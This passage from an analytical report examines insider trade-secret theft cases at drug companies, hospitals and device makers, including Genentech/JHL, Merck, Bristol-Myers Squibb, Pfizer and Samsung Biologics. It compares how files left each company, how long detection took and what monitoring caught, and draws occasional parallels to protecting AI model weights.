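In 2014 JHL needed standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that a drug factory must have before regulators will certify it. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former CEO And COO Of JHL Biotech Charged With Conspiracy* describes a "conversion" project in which employees allegedly used Genentech documents to draft about 90 of these procedures. In some cases they just replaced Genentech's logo with JHL's. They tracked their progress in a spreadsheet. Lin later admitted knowing that employees were using the documents and that this was theft.

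The stolen material was attractive because regulators had already accepted it. In January 2014 Allen Lam sent the founders a Pulmozyme test "used by the innovator", meaning Genentech, and remarked that the authorities knew the test. A draft presentation from that May included a promise to develop the Pulmozyme tests six to twelve months faster than the industry norm. JHL had only about 90 employees in mid-2015, yet by 2018 it had permission to begin human trials of versions of all four drugs. It is uncertain how much of that speed came from theft. JHL also employed experienced people, and prosecutors alleged only that the converted procedures had saved it "thousands of dollars", a surprisingly small figure.

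In December 2016 the French drug company Sanofi paid JHL $101 million, about $80 million of it for JHL securities and $21 million under an agreement on biologic products. Jordanov signed the agreements, which prosecutors said contained a false assurance that JHL had not misappropriated anyone's intellectual property. Both founders admitted that Sanofi would not have invested if it had known the truth. According to Genentech's dates, it had begun to suspect JHL a few weeks before Sanofi signed. JHL's value peaked at about $916 million and, according to prosecutors, crashed in 2019 after some of the allegations became public.

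### Prison terms and four abandoned drugs

Alsup sentenced Jordanov and Lin to a year and a day each in March 2022. Their plea agreements covered conspiracy to commit trade secret theft and wire fraud, and prosecutors dropped the other charges, including money laundering, according to Fierce Pharma's *Biotech execs who pinched Genentech trade secrets headed to prison*. The Lams received six months each and fines of more than $10,000, according to Fierce Pharma's *In trade secrets case, ex-Genentech staffer and husband get 6-month prison sentences*. Allen had also admitted filing four false tax returns that left out consulting income. Quach gave the FBI information, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, and got nine months' probation and a $2,025 fine, according to Big Molecule Watch's *Genentech v. JHL case schedule extended* (2020). JHL avoided prosecution by cooperating for nearly three years.

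For JHL, the civil settlement was probably the heavier penalty. In September 2019 it agreed to abandon all four biosimilars, destroy the cells it had developed to make them and let Genentech make unannounced checks. Fierce Pharma's *Genentech settles fight over cancer drug trade secrets with Taiwan's JHL* reported that JHL would repay Genentech's legal and investigation costs but pay no other damages. JHL's new chief executive insisted that most of its planned biosimilars were unaffected, though none of those was yet in human trials.

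A year later the two companies asked Alsup to turn the terms into a permanent injunction. Big Molecule Watch's *Genentech, Inc. and JHL Biotech, Inc. File a Stipulation* (2020) reported that he asked why they needed a court order that might restrict competition when they could settle privately. The question was fair because abandoning the drugs also removed a potential source of cheaper medicine.

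Destroying cell lines is a suitable remedy in biotech. A court could similarly order an AI company to delete a model built with stolen methods, but the engineers would still know what they had learned from building it.

### Friends and former colleagues

When the grand jury indicted Xanthe Lam, she was 66, had worked at Genentech for three decades, and had several patents. As in the GSK case, neither a background check nor a focus on people who resign would have helped. Her seniority gave her wide access and made her valuable to JHL as a coach.

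Prosecutors charged commercial theft, not economic espionage, and named no government as a sponsor. JHL had a factory in Wuhan and hoped to sell in China, but its known backers included Sanofi and the American venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins. Both founders had homes in California.

The important connections were personal. Lin was an old friend of Lam's, Chan was the son of a family friend, and Quach was a former colleague. JHL openly advertised how many of its staff came from Genentech, and it kept recruiting there. People who leave large AI companies to found competitors also tend to hire their former colleagues. Most of this hiring is legitimate, and California, where many of these companies are based, is unusually protective of an employee's right to change jobs. But a start-up that knows whom to contact and what that person can access can find an insider without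 the help of a foreign intelligence service.

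## Cases of departing employees and lone scientists

Yu Xue and Xanthe Lam kept their jobs for years while supplying competitors. Other insiders take what they want in a few weeks, often just before they leave, so the employer has much less time to notice. Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb noticed within weeks, but Sanofi found out only after somebody had put its compounds on the market.

| Insider and employer | Material | First known taking | What exposed it | Outcome |
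|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafat Quadri, Merck | Thousands of research and strategy files | September 2019 | Merck's security system flagged file transfers | Arrested January 2021; no reported outcome |
| Shalin Jhaveri, Bristol-Myers Squibb | More than 1,300 documents | Late 2009 | A warning from corporate security | About a year in jail, then deportation |
| Employee who moved to Lotte, Samsung Biologics | Operating procedures | June 2022 | Unclear, but Samsung filed a complaint about two months later | Two years, suspended |
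| Another Samsung Biologics employee | 175 trade secrets | Unclear | Unclear | Three years in prison |
| Yunhai Li, MD Anderson | Up to 90 gigabytes of research data | Unclear | A hospital inquiry, then an airport search | 364 days in jail |
| Chih-Yee Jen, Philips (medical devices) | X-ray tube technology | 2017 | Unclear, but Philips sued in April 2019 | Convicted, sentencing due January 2027 |
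| Yuan Li, Sanofi | Data on drug compounds | October 2008 | Sanofi staff saw the compounds on sale | 18 months in prison |

### What Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb saw

Shafat Quadri worked from 2015 as a director of medical and scientific affairs in immuno-oncology, the use of the immune system to fight cancer. He left on September 30, 2019, to join a competitor. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Researcher Charged with Theft of Trade Secrets from New Jersey-Based Pharmaceutical Company* names neither employer, but Fierce Biotech's *Ex-Merck scientist accused of stealing trade secrets on Keytruda* identifies them as Merck and AstraZeneca, partly from the code number of Merck's cancer drug Keytruda.

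Quadri had authorized access to sensitive research. Prosecutors allege that he copied thousands of files before he left, including research protocols, data on compounds and strategic plans. He allegedly used USB devices that Merck had not approved, emailed at least twelve documents to his private accounts and sent three more to an address at his next employer. Some of the files were unrelated to his work.

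Merck's security system flagged file transfers, according to Fierce Biotech, and the company began an internal investigation. It is unclear which transfers triggered the alert. Merck contacted the FBI in October, within about a month of Quadri's last day. No comparable alert appears in the GSK or Genentech records.

The alarm did not keep the files inside Merck. When the FBI searched Quadri's house months later, it reportedly found two USB drives used for the transfers, along with paper copies of confidential documents, many of them about Keytruda. A company that detects a theft this fast can warn the new employer before anyone uses the material, though a month would be far too long for model weights. AstraZeneca seems to have helped, since prosecutors thanked security officials there and at Merck.

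Prosecutors filed their complaint on December 31, 2020, according to BioSpace's *Trade Secrets, Theft Allegations Levied Against Merck Employee*, and the FBI arrested Quadri two weeks later. News coverage seems to end there, with no report of a plea, a trial or a dismissal. The evidence sounds strong, but charges can be dismissed, as those against the Eli Lilly scientists were (Ellis, 2014, *Lilly trade secrets case dismissed for lack of evidence*).

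Bristol-Myers Squibb caught its insider, Shalin Jhaveri, while he was still an employee. He had joined the company's site in Syracuse, New York, in November 2007 and was in a management training program. The Associated Press's *Former Bristol-Myers Worker Charged With Trade Theft* (2010) reported that the program rotated him through several departments, the last of them one of the more sensitive. Such a program is close to the opposite of compartmentalization because it is meant to show one person how the whole business works, and Jhaveri wanted to start his own drug company in India.

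The FBI said that, starting in late 2009, he downloaded more than 1,300 documents to his laptop and portable hard drives. The documents included hundreds of standard operating procedures. The law blog post *Employee Charged with Theft of Company Trade Secrets*, from Trade Secrets & Employee Mobility, puts the total at over 45 gigabytes and mentions procedures for producing a melanoma drug.

On December 22, 2009, corporate security told the company's computer experts that Jhaveri was taking confidential material. CHEManager's *Ex-Bristol-Myers Worker Pleads To Secrets Theft*, which cites court papers, adds that they learned a few days later of his plan to start the business with his father. His work laptop held an application to the Indian government to set up a biopharmaceutical company. The blog post says such documents led the company to start tracking him, but that doesn't quite fit the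 order of events in the court papers, so it is uncertain what first alerted corporate security.

The application to open a competing firm was probably the most useful thing the company found. A trainee might download hundreds of procedures just to learn the job, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the application. Jhaveri later admitted that he had used techniques to disguise what he was doing, but he had left his business plans on a company computer.

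The FBI then ran a sting. In January 2010 Jhaveri began communicating with a supposed investor, who was an undercover informant according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Former Employee Gets Year for Stealing Bristol-Myers Squibb Trade Secrets* (2011). The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Employee of Bristol-Myers Pleads Guilty to Theft of Trade Secrets* (2010) says Jhaveri gave the investor access to stolen secrets through an email account he had created for the purpose. When the investor asked whether this was everything he needed, Jhaveri said it was. He flew to Chicago for one meeting and brought more secrets to another in a Syracuse hotel room, where agents arrested him on February 2.

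A prosecutor told the Associated Press that Jhaveri's thefts had gone on for an extended period but were most active "in the last few weeks". Bristol-Myers Squibb and the authorities had known about him for several weeks by then, so much of the copying probably happened while they were watching. The company risked further theft for six weeks, and the only known recipient was working for the FBI. Genentech took the same risk with Lam for eleven months.

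Jhaveri pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, in an agreement that covered only three documents. The court sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, fined him $5,000 and made him forfeit the laptop and hard drive, according to *Former Bristol-Myers Employee Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2011). He then faced deportation proceedings.

### Two convictions over Samsung Biologics documents

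Samsung Biologics, a South Korean manufacturer of biologic drugs, also seems to have reacted quickly in one case. In June 2022 an employee leaving for a competitor, Lotte Biologics, took trade secrets, including quality assurance procedures. In August Samsung filed complaints against four former employees who had gone to Lotte. Prosecutors indicted one of the four in March 2023, according to Daum News' *Lotte Biologics employee indicted for stealing trade secrets from Samsung*.

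It is unclear what Samsung had seen. Four people leaving for the same competitor would be enough reason to review their recent downloads, which requires no advanced software. In February 2026, the Incheon District Court sentenced the employee to two years in prison, suspended for four years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Biologics Employee Who Leaked Trade Secrets to Lotte Biologics*.

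The same court had been harsher with another former employee in July 2025. Financial News (2025) reported that this person removed 175 trade secrets in ten days, enough to fill more than 3,700 sheets of A4 paper. If the documents left the building as printouts, that is about 370 sheets a day, a stack nearly four centimeters thick. Software that inspects email and uploads would not have detected the printouts, but a print log or a bag search might have.

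The judge imposed a sentence of three years in prison and ordered immediate detention. The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Biologics Employee Detained in Court* quotes the judge's reasons, which were that the quantity of material was substantial and that it included "national core technologies" in biotechnology. Both are easier to establish than intended loss, which mattered so much in Yu Xue's sentencing. But the suspended sentence in the Lotte case suggests that Korean courts do not always send such defendants to prison.

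### The copy that MD Anderson missed

Yunhai Li came to the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston in 2022 as a postdoctoral researcher. He worked on a vaccine to stop breast cancer from spreading, with funding from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Defense. He had access to the data because he was helping to produce it. ABC13's *Doctor accused of stealing confidential US government funded research* (2025) reports that Li wrote in a sworn statement that he had taken up to 90 gigabytes of research by the time the project was about 70 percent finished.

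MD Anderson discovered at least part of this itself. In June 2025 its officials confronted Li about data he had downloaded onto personal devices, according to Texas Scorecard's *Former MD Anderson Researcher Pleads Guilty to Stealing Cancer Research for China*. Northeast Herald's *Chinese doctor accused of trying to smuggle cancer research* reported that he had also uploaded files to his personal Google Drive account and deleted them when the hospital found out. He assured the hospital that the material was permanently gone, but he had another copy on a Chinese cloud service.

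Li resigned on July 1, during the internal investigation. On July 9, customs officers stopped him at a Houston airport as he tried to leave for China, according to The Daily Texan's *Former MD Anderson researcher charged with stealing cancer research to China* (2025). They found evidence on his laptop that he had uploaded MD Anderson data to Baidu, the Chinese internet company. The hospital could ask him to empty an account it knew about, but it had only his word that he had no others.

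It is unclear whether anyone had told customs to look out for him, but a tip seems likelier than luck because he had resigned in the middle of an investigation eight days earlier. Federal agents made a similar stop at Chicago's O'Hare airport around 2015, when they intercepted a cast-iron company's employee on his way to a Chinese rival. *Jury Convicts Businessman Intercepted at O'Hare of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Grimes, 2019) describes his 2019 conviction.

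A border inspection comes very late and works only on people who travel with the evidence. In Li's case, it exposed the second copy but could not retrieve it, because the data was already on a Chinese company's servers. An inspection could be more useful against someone carrying model weights. If a company's egress limit made it too slow to send terabytes over the network, a thief might have to carry the weights out on a drive, which an officer could find. Inspections would not detect a training method that a researcher had memorized.

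Li told investigators that the work was "going to waste" and wrote that it was "a product of my efforts over the last three years", which in his view gave him a right to keep the data. His supervisor had asked the National Institutes of Health and the hospital to let him continue collaborating from China. Li said that he had heard of no answer by the time he resigned and that he took the data partly because he expected a refusal. A prompt decision, with a clear statement of what he could keep, might have changed his mind and would have taken the hospital little effort. AI researchers who leave a company after years on one method may feel just as strongly that it belongs to them.

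Li had also falsely certified that he had no foreign research funding or outside affiliations. A Chinese hospital was holding his old job open and paid him a reduced salary through 2023, and he was receiving money from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Unlike Lam's secret job at JHL, some of this was public, because Li published research for the Chinese hospital while he worked in Houston. A search for his name in scientific journals could have raised questions about his affiliations years earlier.

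Texas prosecutors charged Li with theft of trade secrets and tampering with a government record. On March 6, 2026, he pleaded guilty to a reduced charge of attempted theft, and prosecutors dropped the charge over the false forms. The court sentenced him to 364 days in jail, 196 of which he had already served. According to court records, he would be deported afterwards.

### An engineer at a closing factory

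Chih-Yee Jen began working in 2006 at a Philips factory in Aurora, Illinois, that developed and made X-ray tubes for CT scanners. In 2017, as Philips prepared to close the factory, the Chinese company Kunshan GuoLi and its vice president, Xiaoqin Du, contacted him about creating a competing business in the United States. Prosecutors said that while still at Philips, Jen shared confidential documents with GuoLi, copied X-ray tube secrets from internal databases and recruited other Philips engineers (Peoples Gazette, *Philips engineer convicted for stealing trade secrets for Chinese competitor Kunshan GuoLi*, 2026).

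In the GSK case the scientists apparently sought Chinese money, whereas here the competitor made the approach, when a whole team of specialists was about to lose its jobs. An AI company that closes a research group or lays off much of its staff would give a rival the same opportunity.

Philips used the standard exit paperwork. Its *Second Amended Complaint* (2020) in a civil suit states that Jen signed a separation agreement around December 15, 2017, two weeks before his last day, promising to keep Philips' information secret in return for severance pay. Philips alleges that he had been in contact with GuoLi since at least August.

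A colleague, Jose Buan, signed a similar agreement around December 20 that included $54,204 in severance and a $34,239 retention bonus. According to Philips, he had already accepted a job with GuoLi's American venture. Later that month he allegedly copied more than 800 files to portable drives, as MassDevice's *Philips trade secret suit against Chinese companies can proceed* reported. Buan was not among the people prosecutors later indicted, so the claims about him come only from Philips' side of a lawsuit. If these claims are true, Philips paid two engineers to keep its secrets after both had arranged to work for a competitor. The agreements strengthened Philips' position in court, but blocking portable drives in December would have protected the files better.

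Philips sued in April 2019, about sixteen months after both men left, and the suit led to the criminal case, according to Radiology Business' *Chinese companies accused of conspiring to steal imaging trade secrets from Philips*. It is uncertain what made Philips suspicious. Heavy copying may not have stood out in a factory where everyone was packing up.

The criminal case took much longer. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced the charges in February 2025 (*Federal Indictment in Chicago Charges Two Chinese Companies and Four Individuals*). In August 2026 a jury convicted Jen of conspiracy and of possessing or attempting to possess stolen trade secrets. The Daily Herald's *Former Aurora engineer convicted of stealing secrets for Chinese company* reports that two other former Philips engineers, Fince Tendian and Vladimir Nevtonenko, had pleaded guilty to possessing stolen secrets. The court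 set Jen's sentencing for January 5, 2027, more than nine years after he left Philips.

The American venture was dissolved more than two years before the indictment. Prosecutors alleged that Du and colleagues later sold products in China that used Philips' secrets. As of late August 2026, neither Du nor the two indicted Chinese companies had been arraigned. Jen's conviction may deter other engineers, but it has done little to deprive the alleged recipients of the technology.

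### Finding out from a rival's product

Yuan Li, a medicinal chemist at Sanofi, also owned half of a company called Abby Pharmtech. According to the Justice Department, she downloaded data on Sanofi's compounds, including their chemical structures, from an internal database between October 2008 and June 2011. She then moved the data to her home computer by email or USB drive.

No alarm seems to have stopped Li. In 2011, Sanofi employees noticed that Abby was offering some of Sanofi's proprietary compounds, 6,000 of them according to the criminal complaint. Akst's *Sanofi Thief Reprimanded* reports that incriminating files then turned up on Li's computer. She pleaded guilty in January 2012 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison and ordered to pay $131,000 in restitution.

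Sanofi was lucky that Li's company offered the compounds openly and that a chemical structure is specific enough for a chemist to recognize. An AI company might recognize a stolen model from its answers if the thief let the public use it. A stolen training method would be much harder to spot, because a rival's model can improve for many reasons that the rival need not disclose.

Two civil suits from 2026 make similar accusations, which no court has yet tested. In June the antibody developer Agensys sued an American cancer research firm and two alleged Chinese affiliates, accusing them of stealing confidential information about its cancer antibodies, according to Law360's *Agensys Sues Biopharmas For Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. On September 25 the gene-editing company Beam Therapeutics sued YolTech Therapeutics of China and its American partner, Serapha Bio. According to *Beam sues 2 biotechs,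 alleging theft of base editing trade secrets* (Wu, 2026), Beam alleges that Zi Jun "Emma" Wang, a scientist it employed from 2021 to 2022, secretly founded YolTech while still working at Beam and filed patent applications based on Beam's secrets five months after leaving. Serapha denies the claims.

Beam sued about four years after Wang left, by which time Serapha had licensed the disputed treatment from YolTech. Patent offices normally keep applications confidential for the first eighteen months, so even a company that watched a former employee's filings closely would have learned of these applications long after she left. Beam may also have been suspicious for some time and waited until there was a product worth suing over.

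## How files left, how long detection took and who noticed

Monitoring software is known to have given the first warning in only two of eleven cases in which insiders took secrets from drug companies, research hospitals and medical manufacturers. In another case a colleague reported a suspicion, and in the Sanofi case employees saw their own company's compounds on sale elsewhere. Nobody has said publicly what first raised suspicion in the other seven.

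Ten of the cases led to criminal charges. One involved Li Chen and Yu Zhou, a married couple who each worked at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio for a decade. According to *Scientist Stole Trade Secrets*, a blog post by the security vendor Fortra, they emailed data to China about exosomes, tiny packets that cells release. Both pleaded guilty, and Chen received 30 months in prison. The eleventh is a civil suit that Pfizer brought against a statistician, Chun Xiao Li. Pfizer gave exact dates, which makes the suit useful to compare with the prosecutions.

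| Employer (insider) | Material | Route | First known taking | First recorded suspicion | Detection lag | Who or what noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech (Xanthe Lam) | Test methods, formulations, factory procedures | Storage devices, personal email, Skype | 2009; May 2013 for JHL | October 11, 2016 | About 7 years; 3 years 5 months for JHL | A colleague, by anonymous tip |
| Sanofi (Yuan Li) | Data on drug compounds | Email or USB drive | October 2008 | 2011, month unknown | 2 to 3 years | A competitor's conduct: compounds on sale |
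| Samsung Biologics (employee who moved to Lotte) | Operating procedures | Unknown | June 2022 | Unknown, by August 2022 | At most about 2 months | Unknown |
| Merck (Shafat Quadri, charged only) | Research and strategy files | USB drives, email | September 2019 | Unknown, by October 8, 2019 | About a month or less | Technical control |
| Bristol-Myers Squibb (Shalin Jhaveri) | Procedures and other documents | Laptop, portable drives | Late 2009 | By December 22, 2009 | Probably weeks | Corporate security, but its own source is unknown |
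| Pfizer (Chun Xiao Li, civil suit) | More than 12,000 files | Google Drive, then an external drive | October 23, 2021 | October 29, 2021 | 6 days | Technical control |
| GSK (Yu Xue) | Antibody research, development procedures | Email, thumb drive | February 13, 2012, perhaps 2010 | Unknown, by December 29, 2015 | Unknown | Unknown |
| MD Anderson (Yunhai Li) | Vaccine research data | Personal devices, Google Drive, Baidu | Unknown, 2022 or later | By June 2025 | Unknown, at most 3½ years | Hospital inquiry, trigger unknown; customs found a second copy |
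| Philips (Chih-Yee Jen) | X-ray tube technology | Unknown | 2017 | Unknown, by April 2019 | Unknown, at most 2 years 4 months | Unknown |
| Nationwide Children's (Li Chen, Yu Zhou) | Exosome research | Email | Unknown | Unknown, by July 2019 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Samsung Biologics (second employee) | 175 trade secrets | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Insiders mostly took files by ordinary routes, including removable drives or personal devices in at least six cases and email in at least four. Only two cases, both from the 2020s, involved Google Drive. No one has alleged that any of the insiders had to guess a password or get through a firewall. Even James Quach, whom Genentech had already fired, used a login that Lam lent him.

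In September 2014, Lam sent her husband a confidential technical report for a JHL scientist and told him to hand over only a hard copy, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Genentech, Inc. v. JHL Biotech, Inc., et al* (2019). A paper copy is hard to trace once it arrives, so Genentech's best chance to detect the leak was as the report left the company.

### Seven years at Genentech, six days at Pfizer

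Detection lag is the time from the first known unauthorized taking to the owner's first recorded suspicion. Lam began downloading documents for JHL in May 2013, and Genentech received the tip about her on October 11, 2016, a lag of about three years and five months. The lag is a month longer if measured to mid-November, when Genentech first suspected JHL itself.

The lag is much longer if counted from the first transfers the Lams admitted to. The U.S. Attorney's Office dates those to 2009 without giving a month, so the lag is between six years nine months and seven years nine months.

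Pfizer's complaint (2021) alleges that Chun Xiao Li, who had a job offer from the biotech company Xencor, moved more than 12,000 files from her work laptop to Google Drive between Saturday, October 23, and Tuesday, October 26, 2021. She was out of the office on the last two days. The security team discovered the transfers on Friday, October 29, six days after the first and three days after the last, while Lam's downloads for JHL went unnoticed about 200 times as long.

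The six days may make Pfizer's detection look faster than it was, though. Li had worked there for 15 years, and the company had introduced its technology for monitoring cloud uploads only that month, so it could easily have missed an upload in September. Pfizer did review her emails, file access and internet activity after the alert, which might have turned up older transfers.

GSK's detection lag can't be calculated because the date of detection isn't known. The criminal complaint came three years and ten months after the first dated email. Fortune reported that the complaint charged crimes from January 1, 2012, which would make the period almost four years, and the later indictment's starting date of 2010 would make it almost six. All three figures are maximums, and the lag would be a few months if GSK's security staff had first noticed something in the spring of 2012.

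### Whether monitoring worked

A company can use monitoring to block a transfer, to raise an alarm while there is still time to act, or to gather evidence about someone already under suspicion. Monitoring worked much better for some of these purposes than for others.

There is little sign that companies blocked file transfers in these cases, partly because a successful block leaves no theft to prosecute. Company rules depend on employees' cooperation. GSK's code of conduct forbade staff to keep company data on USB devices, but Yu Xue copied files to a thumb drive. Merck had a similar rule, according to Fortra, but Quadri allegedly connected a USB device seven times and transferred 1,157 files.

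Pfizer went further and disabled USB access on all company laptops in 2019. Li said the files still ended up on an external hard drive, by way of Google Drive and her personal laptop. The block may have helped by pushing her towards a route that Pfizer had just begun to watch, but Pfizer did not say why she chose it.

Both clear alarms came after the files had left. Pfizer's was early enough to be useful, coming two weeks before Li gave notice and a month before she was due to start at Xencor. Pfizer deactivated her system access, laptop and badge that night.

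Getting the files back was much harder, because an employer can switch off its own laptop remotely but has to ask for an employee's. Human resources and security staff phoned Li on October 29, and by the time forensic specialists spoke to her a couple of hours later, she had emptied the Google Drive account. They asked her to bring in her hard drive and personal laptop on Monday. The examiners found that someone had deleted hundreds of files and folders with Pfizer-related names from the hard drive on Saturday night. They also concluded that the laptop was most likely not the one she had used, so another computer probably still held the 12,000 files.

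All of this is Pfizer's account. NBC 7 San Diego later noted that the suit was dismissed. The dismissal may be weak evidence about the merits, because Pfizer had planned from the start to take the dispute to arbitration.

Merck was slower, according to dates from Fortra, which has a commercial reason to stress other products' failures. Merck had a data loss prevention tool, but its security team did not forensically review Quadri's laptop until October 8, about a month after the copying. On October 1, the day after his last day at Merck, he allegedly sent company files from his old Merck email account to his new one at AstraZeneca. Closing the account on time would have prevented that email without any need for software to detect unusual behavior.

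The rate of copying probably explains much of the difference in detection time. Twelve thousand files in four days is 3,000 a day. Yu Xue's share of the GSK theft was about 200 documents, and the dated emails run from February 2012 to August 2015, so she averaged fewer than five a month. An alert sensitive enough to catch five documents a month would go off for nearly every scientist. Jhaveri, who took more than 1,300 documents, also attracted attention within weeks, though it is unclear whether software played any part in that.

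Monitoring was far better at supplying evidence than at detecting theft. WHYY reported that investigators reconstructed the GSK scheme from several years of email. Genentech's download logs and backups showed what Lam had taken years earlier, and Merck used USB logs to count the files. Pfizer's examiners could tell they had the wrong laptop because it lacked the user profile that contained the download folder they were looking for.

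In the four cases with a known trigger, software never caught a trusted employee who took a little at a time. It did catch two people who allegedly copied files in bulk as they were leaving their jobs, but days or weeks late. The trigger is unknown in the other seven cases, so software may have noticed first in anywhere from two to nine of the eleven. GSK may have kept a detection by its software private, while companies that have to prove "reasonable measures" in court have an incentive to praise their own systems.

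### Theft in the last month of employment

Larger collections of cases make it possible to test part of this pattern. The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied hundreds of computer crimes by insiders in critical American industries. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009) presents a model based on 35 of these cases, all involving intellectual property theft.

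CERT's researchers found two overlapping profiles in cases of insider theft, though they had hoped to find a single pattern like the one in almost every case of insider IT sabotage. A chapter of their guide to insider threats, published on InformIT, describes both profiles. The *entitled independent* acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. The *ambitious leader* recruits other insiders to steal for some larger purpose. The cases split about evenly between the two. A technical note from the Software Engineering Institute (2011) describes how the first type moves from a sense of entitlement through dissatisfaction to theft and deception, and how the second plans the theft and gains more access.

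Some of the biotech insiders fit these descriptions well. Yunhai Li wrote that MD Anderson's data was the product of his own efforts, a clear statement of entitlement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Yu Xue told a correspondent that she had "absolute control" of Renopharma. A GSK colleague also supplied documents. Lam is harder to place. She helped Quach take documents, but the scheme's leaders were JHL's founders, who no longer worked at Genentech.

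The profiles don't help much in predicting how long a theft will last. Like Quadri, Sanofi's Yuan Li seems to have worked alone inside the company, but she went unnoticed for two or three years. She was supplying a side business and had no need to hurry, whereas Quadri was about to leave.

The Software Engineering Institute (2012) reported CERT's finding that many insiders who stole intellectual property did so within 30 days of their termination, and it proposed extra monitoring of people who are leaving. Cyderes' *Insider Threat Profiles*, a security vendor's summary of CERT's work, says that most stole "at least some information" in the 60-day window from 30 days before resignation to 30 days after. It also says that 40 percent of the thieves were starting a job at a competitor, a third wanted to start their own business, and very few stole in order to sell.

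That majority includes everyone who took at least some documents in their final month, even an employee who had already been taking them for four years. The finding is a good reason to check departing employees, many of whom will have taken something recently, but it does not mean that most theft begins when someone decides to leave.

Only three of the eleven cases clearly fit the window: Quadri, Chun Xiao Li and the Samsung employee who left for Lotte. Li's dates also show how much the choice of start date matters. She gave notice on November 12 and named November 24 as her last day. Her first upload was 20 days before the notice but 32 days before the last day, so a 30-day review counting back from her departure would have missed that upload. Monitoring that began only when she gave notice would have started 17 days after her last upload. To be useful, an exit review has to cover activity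 from before the notice, so the company must already have been keeping logs.

Neither Yu Xue nor Lam resigned. *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, a white paper with its own versions of the two profiles, treats exit and termination planning as a way to find both types. Yu Xue did expect to leave GSK eventually, and wrote that she would quit "right away" if Renopharma got really good data. An exit review might have exposed her then, but Renopharma would already have had what it needed.

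A later study by the Software Engineering Institute (2013) examined the case for reviewing departing employees and offered guidance on fitting the review to a particular organization. These CERT studies are now more than a decade old, and newer evidence comes mostly from individual lawsuits. In March 2026 Johnson & Johnson sued a former associate director, alleging that she downloaded more than 7,000 confidential documents to a personal device in the months before she left in November 2025 (Fierce Pharma, *J&J files trade secret lawsuit against former oncology employee*). If so, a review limited to her last 30 days would have caught only some of the downloads.

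### What the prosecution studies measure

Studies of Economic Espionage Act prosecutions cover more cases but reveal less about timing. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* covers about 124 prosecutions, and Law360's *A Look At 16 Years Of EEA Prosecutions* (2012) dates that total to September 2012. That is about eight a year across the American economy. The Bloomberg Law analysis sorts the cases by eleven features, including the defendant's relationship to the victim, the adequacy of protective measures and the sentence, but not by how long the theft lasted or who discovered it.

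Other researchers had different aims. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a study that used press releases, indictments and docket information from prosecutions between 1996 and 2014 to find out what kinds of organizations were victims. An essay by Searle, then at the University of Abertay Dundee, combines statistics on the cases with an analysis of how the threat of prison changes the incentives of companies and thieves. To check the lags in the biotech cases, researchers would need to know when each theft happened and when it was detected. The detection date is often missing, even from an indictment as long as the one in the GSK case.

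### Thefts that never reach court

Prosecuted cases include only thefts that somebody discovered. If an employee began copying files in 2015 and nobody has noticed, the detection lag has already passed ten years, but the case is missing from the data. Omitting such cases makes detection look faster and monitoring look more successful than they are.

The same problem distorts comparisons over time. A theft that began in 2021 and took as long to discover as Lam's would not come to light until 2028, so the recent cases known now are bound to include too many short lags. Merck and Pfizer detected their insiders quickly in 2019 and 2021, perhaps because the software had improved since Lam's theft, but their speed alone doesn't establish that.

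The absence of thefts that companies catch early biases the figures in the opposite direction. If software blocks an upload, or a manager recovers the files the next morning, there may be no loss worth prosecuting. Without these cases, observed detection times are too long and monitoring looks less effective than it is.

Companies and prosecutors then filter the remaining cases. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says the government passes over trade secret cases for reasons that include limited budgets, a focus on national security and financial fraud, the complexity of the investigations, and the victim's ability to sue instead. Many victims do sue. BioSpace mentions a 2019 civil suit in which the drug company CSL Behring accused a senior director of taking more than 21,000 files from 2,500 folders. Bayer made a similar complaint in 2020 about hundreds of files sent to personal email and Dropbox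 accounts. Counting only prosecutions would leave out both cases, as well as the Pfizer case, where detection took six days.

It is unclear how this filter affects the detection lags. Some long lags may be missing because companies that discovered a theft late kept quiet about the monitoring failure to avoid embarrassment. Some short lags may also be missing because companies that caught a departing employee within a week settled for getting the files back, which leaves successful monitoring out of the record. The second is probably more common because there is less damage to pursue, but that is a guess.

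An invented example shows how badly these gaps could mislead. Suppose 20 employees steal from a group of companies, and monitoring catches 12 of them within days. The companies deal with ten of those privately, and prosecutors charge the other two. Tips expose four more employees after several years, prosecutors charge them all, and the last four thefts are never discovered. Suppose instead that monitoring catches only two of the 20, tips again expose four, prosecutors charge all six, and 14 thefts are never discovered. Both versions produce six prosecutions, two of which began with monitoring. But monitoring caught 60 percent of the thieves in the first version and 10 percent in the second.

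The dates also contain errors. True lags may be longer than the calculated ones because the first known taking can be no earlier than the surviving evidence, and Genentech's download logs went back only to July 2013. The calculated lag is too long when the date of a complaint or lawsuit has to replace an undisclosed date of first suspicion.

Selection also inflates the apparent value of monitoring as a source of evidence, the one job it appeared to do well. Prosecutors prefer tangible proof of copying, so a theft that left logs or emails is much more likely to end in charges than one that left only a colleague's suspicion. That preference partly explains the near-perfect record of logs as evidence, so the record is a poor guide to how often a company that suspects someone will find anything in its logs.

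## How much foreign recruitment explains

In at least four of the eleven biotech cases, either the secrets or the insider was headed for China, and US officials have often blamed such thefts on recruitment by the Chinese government. That explanation can cover four different situations. An intelligence service may tell an insider what to take. A government may hire the insider through a talent program, which offers money or posts to researchers who bring their expertise to the sponsoring country. A government may subsidize a start-up that the insider had already planned. Or a foreign company may simply offer the insider a job.

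| Situation | Evidence it tends to leave | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| A state directs the theft | Instructions, secret payments, contracts with a go-between | DuPont, whose engineers a go-between allegedly recruited for Chinese state companies |
| A talent program offers a post | Application, résumé, reference letters, a start date | Haitao Xiang at Monsanto |
| A government subsidizes the insider's start-up | A company registration, then grant payments | Renopharma, registered in 2012, with its first recorded grant in 2014 |
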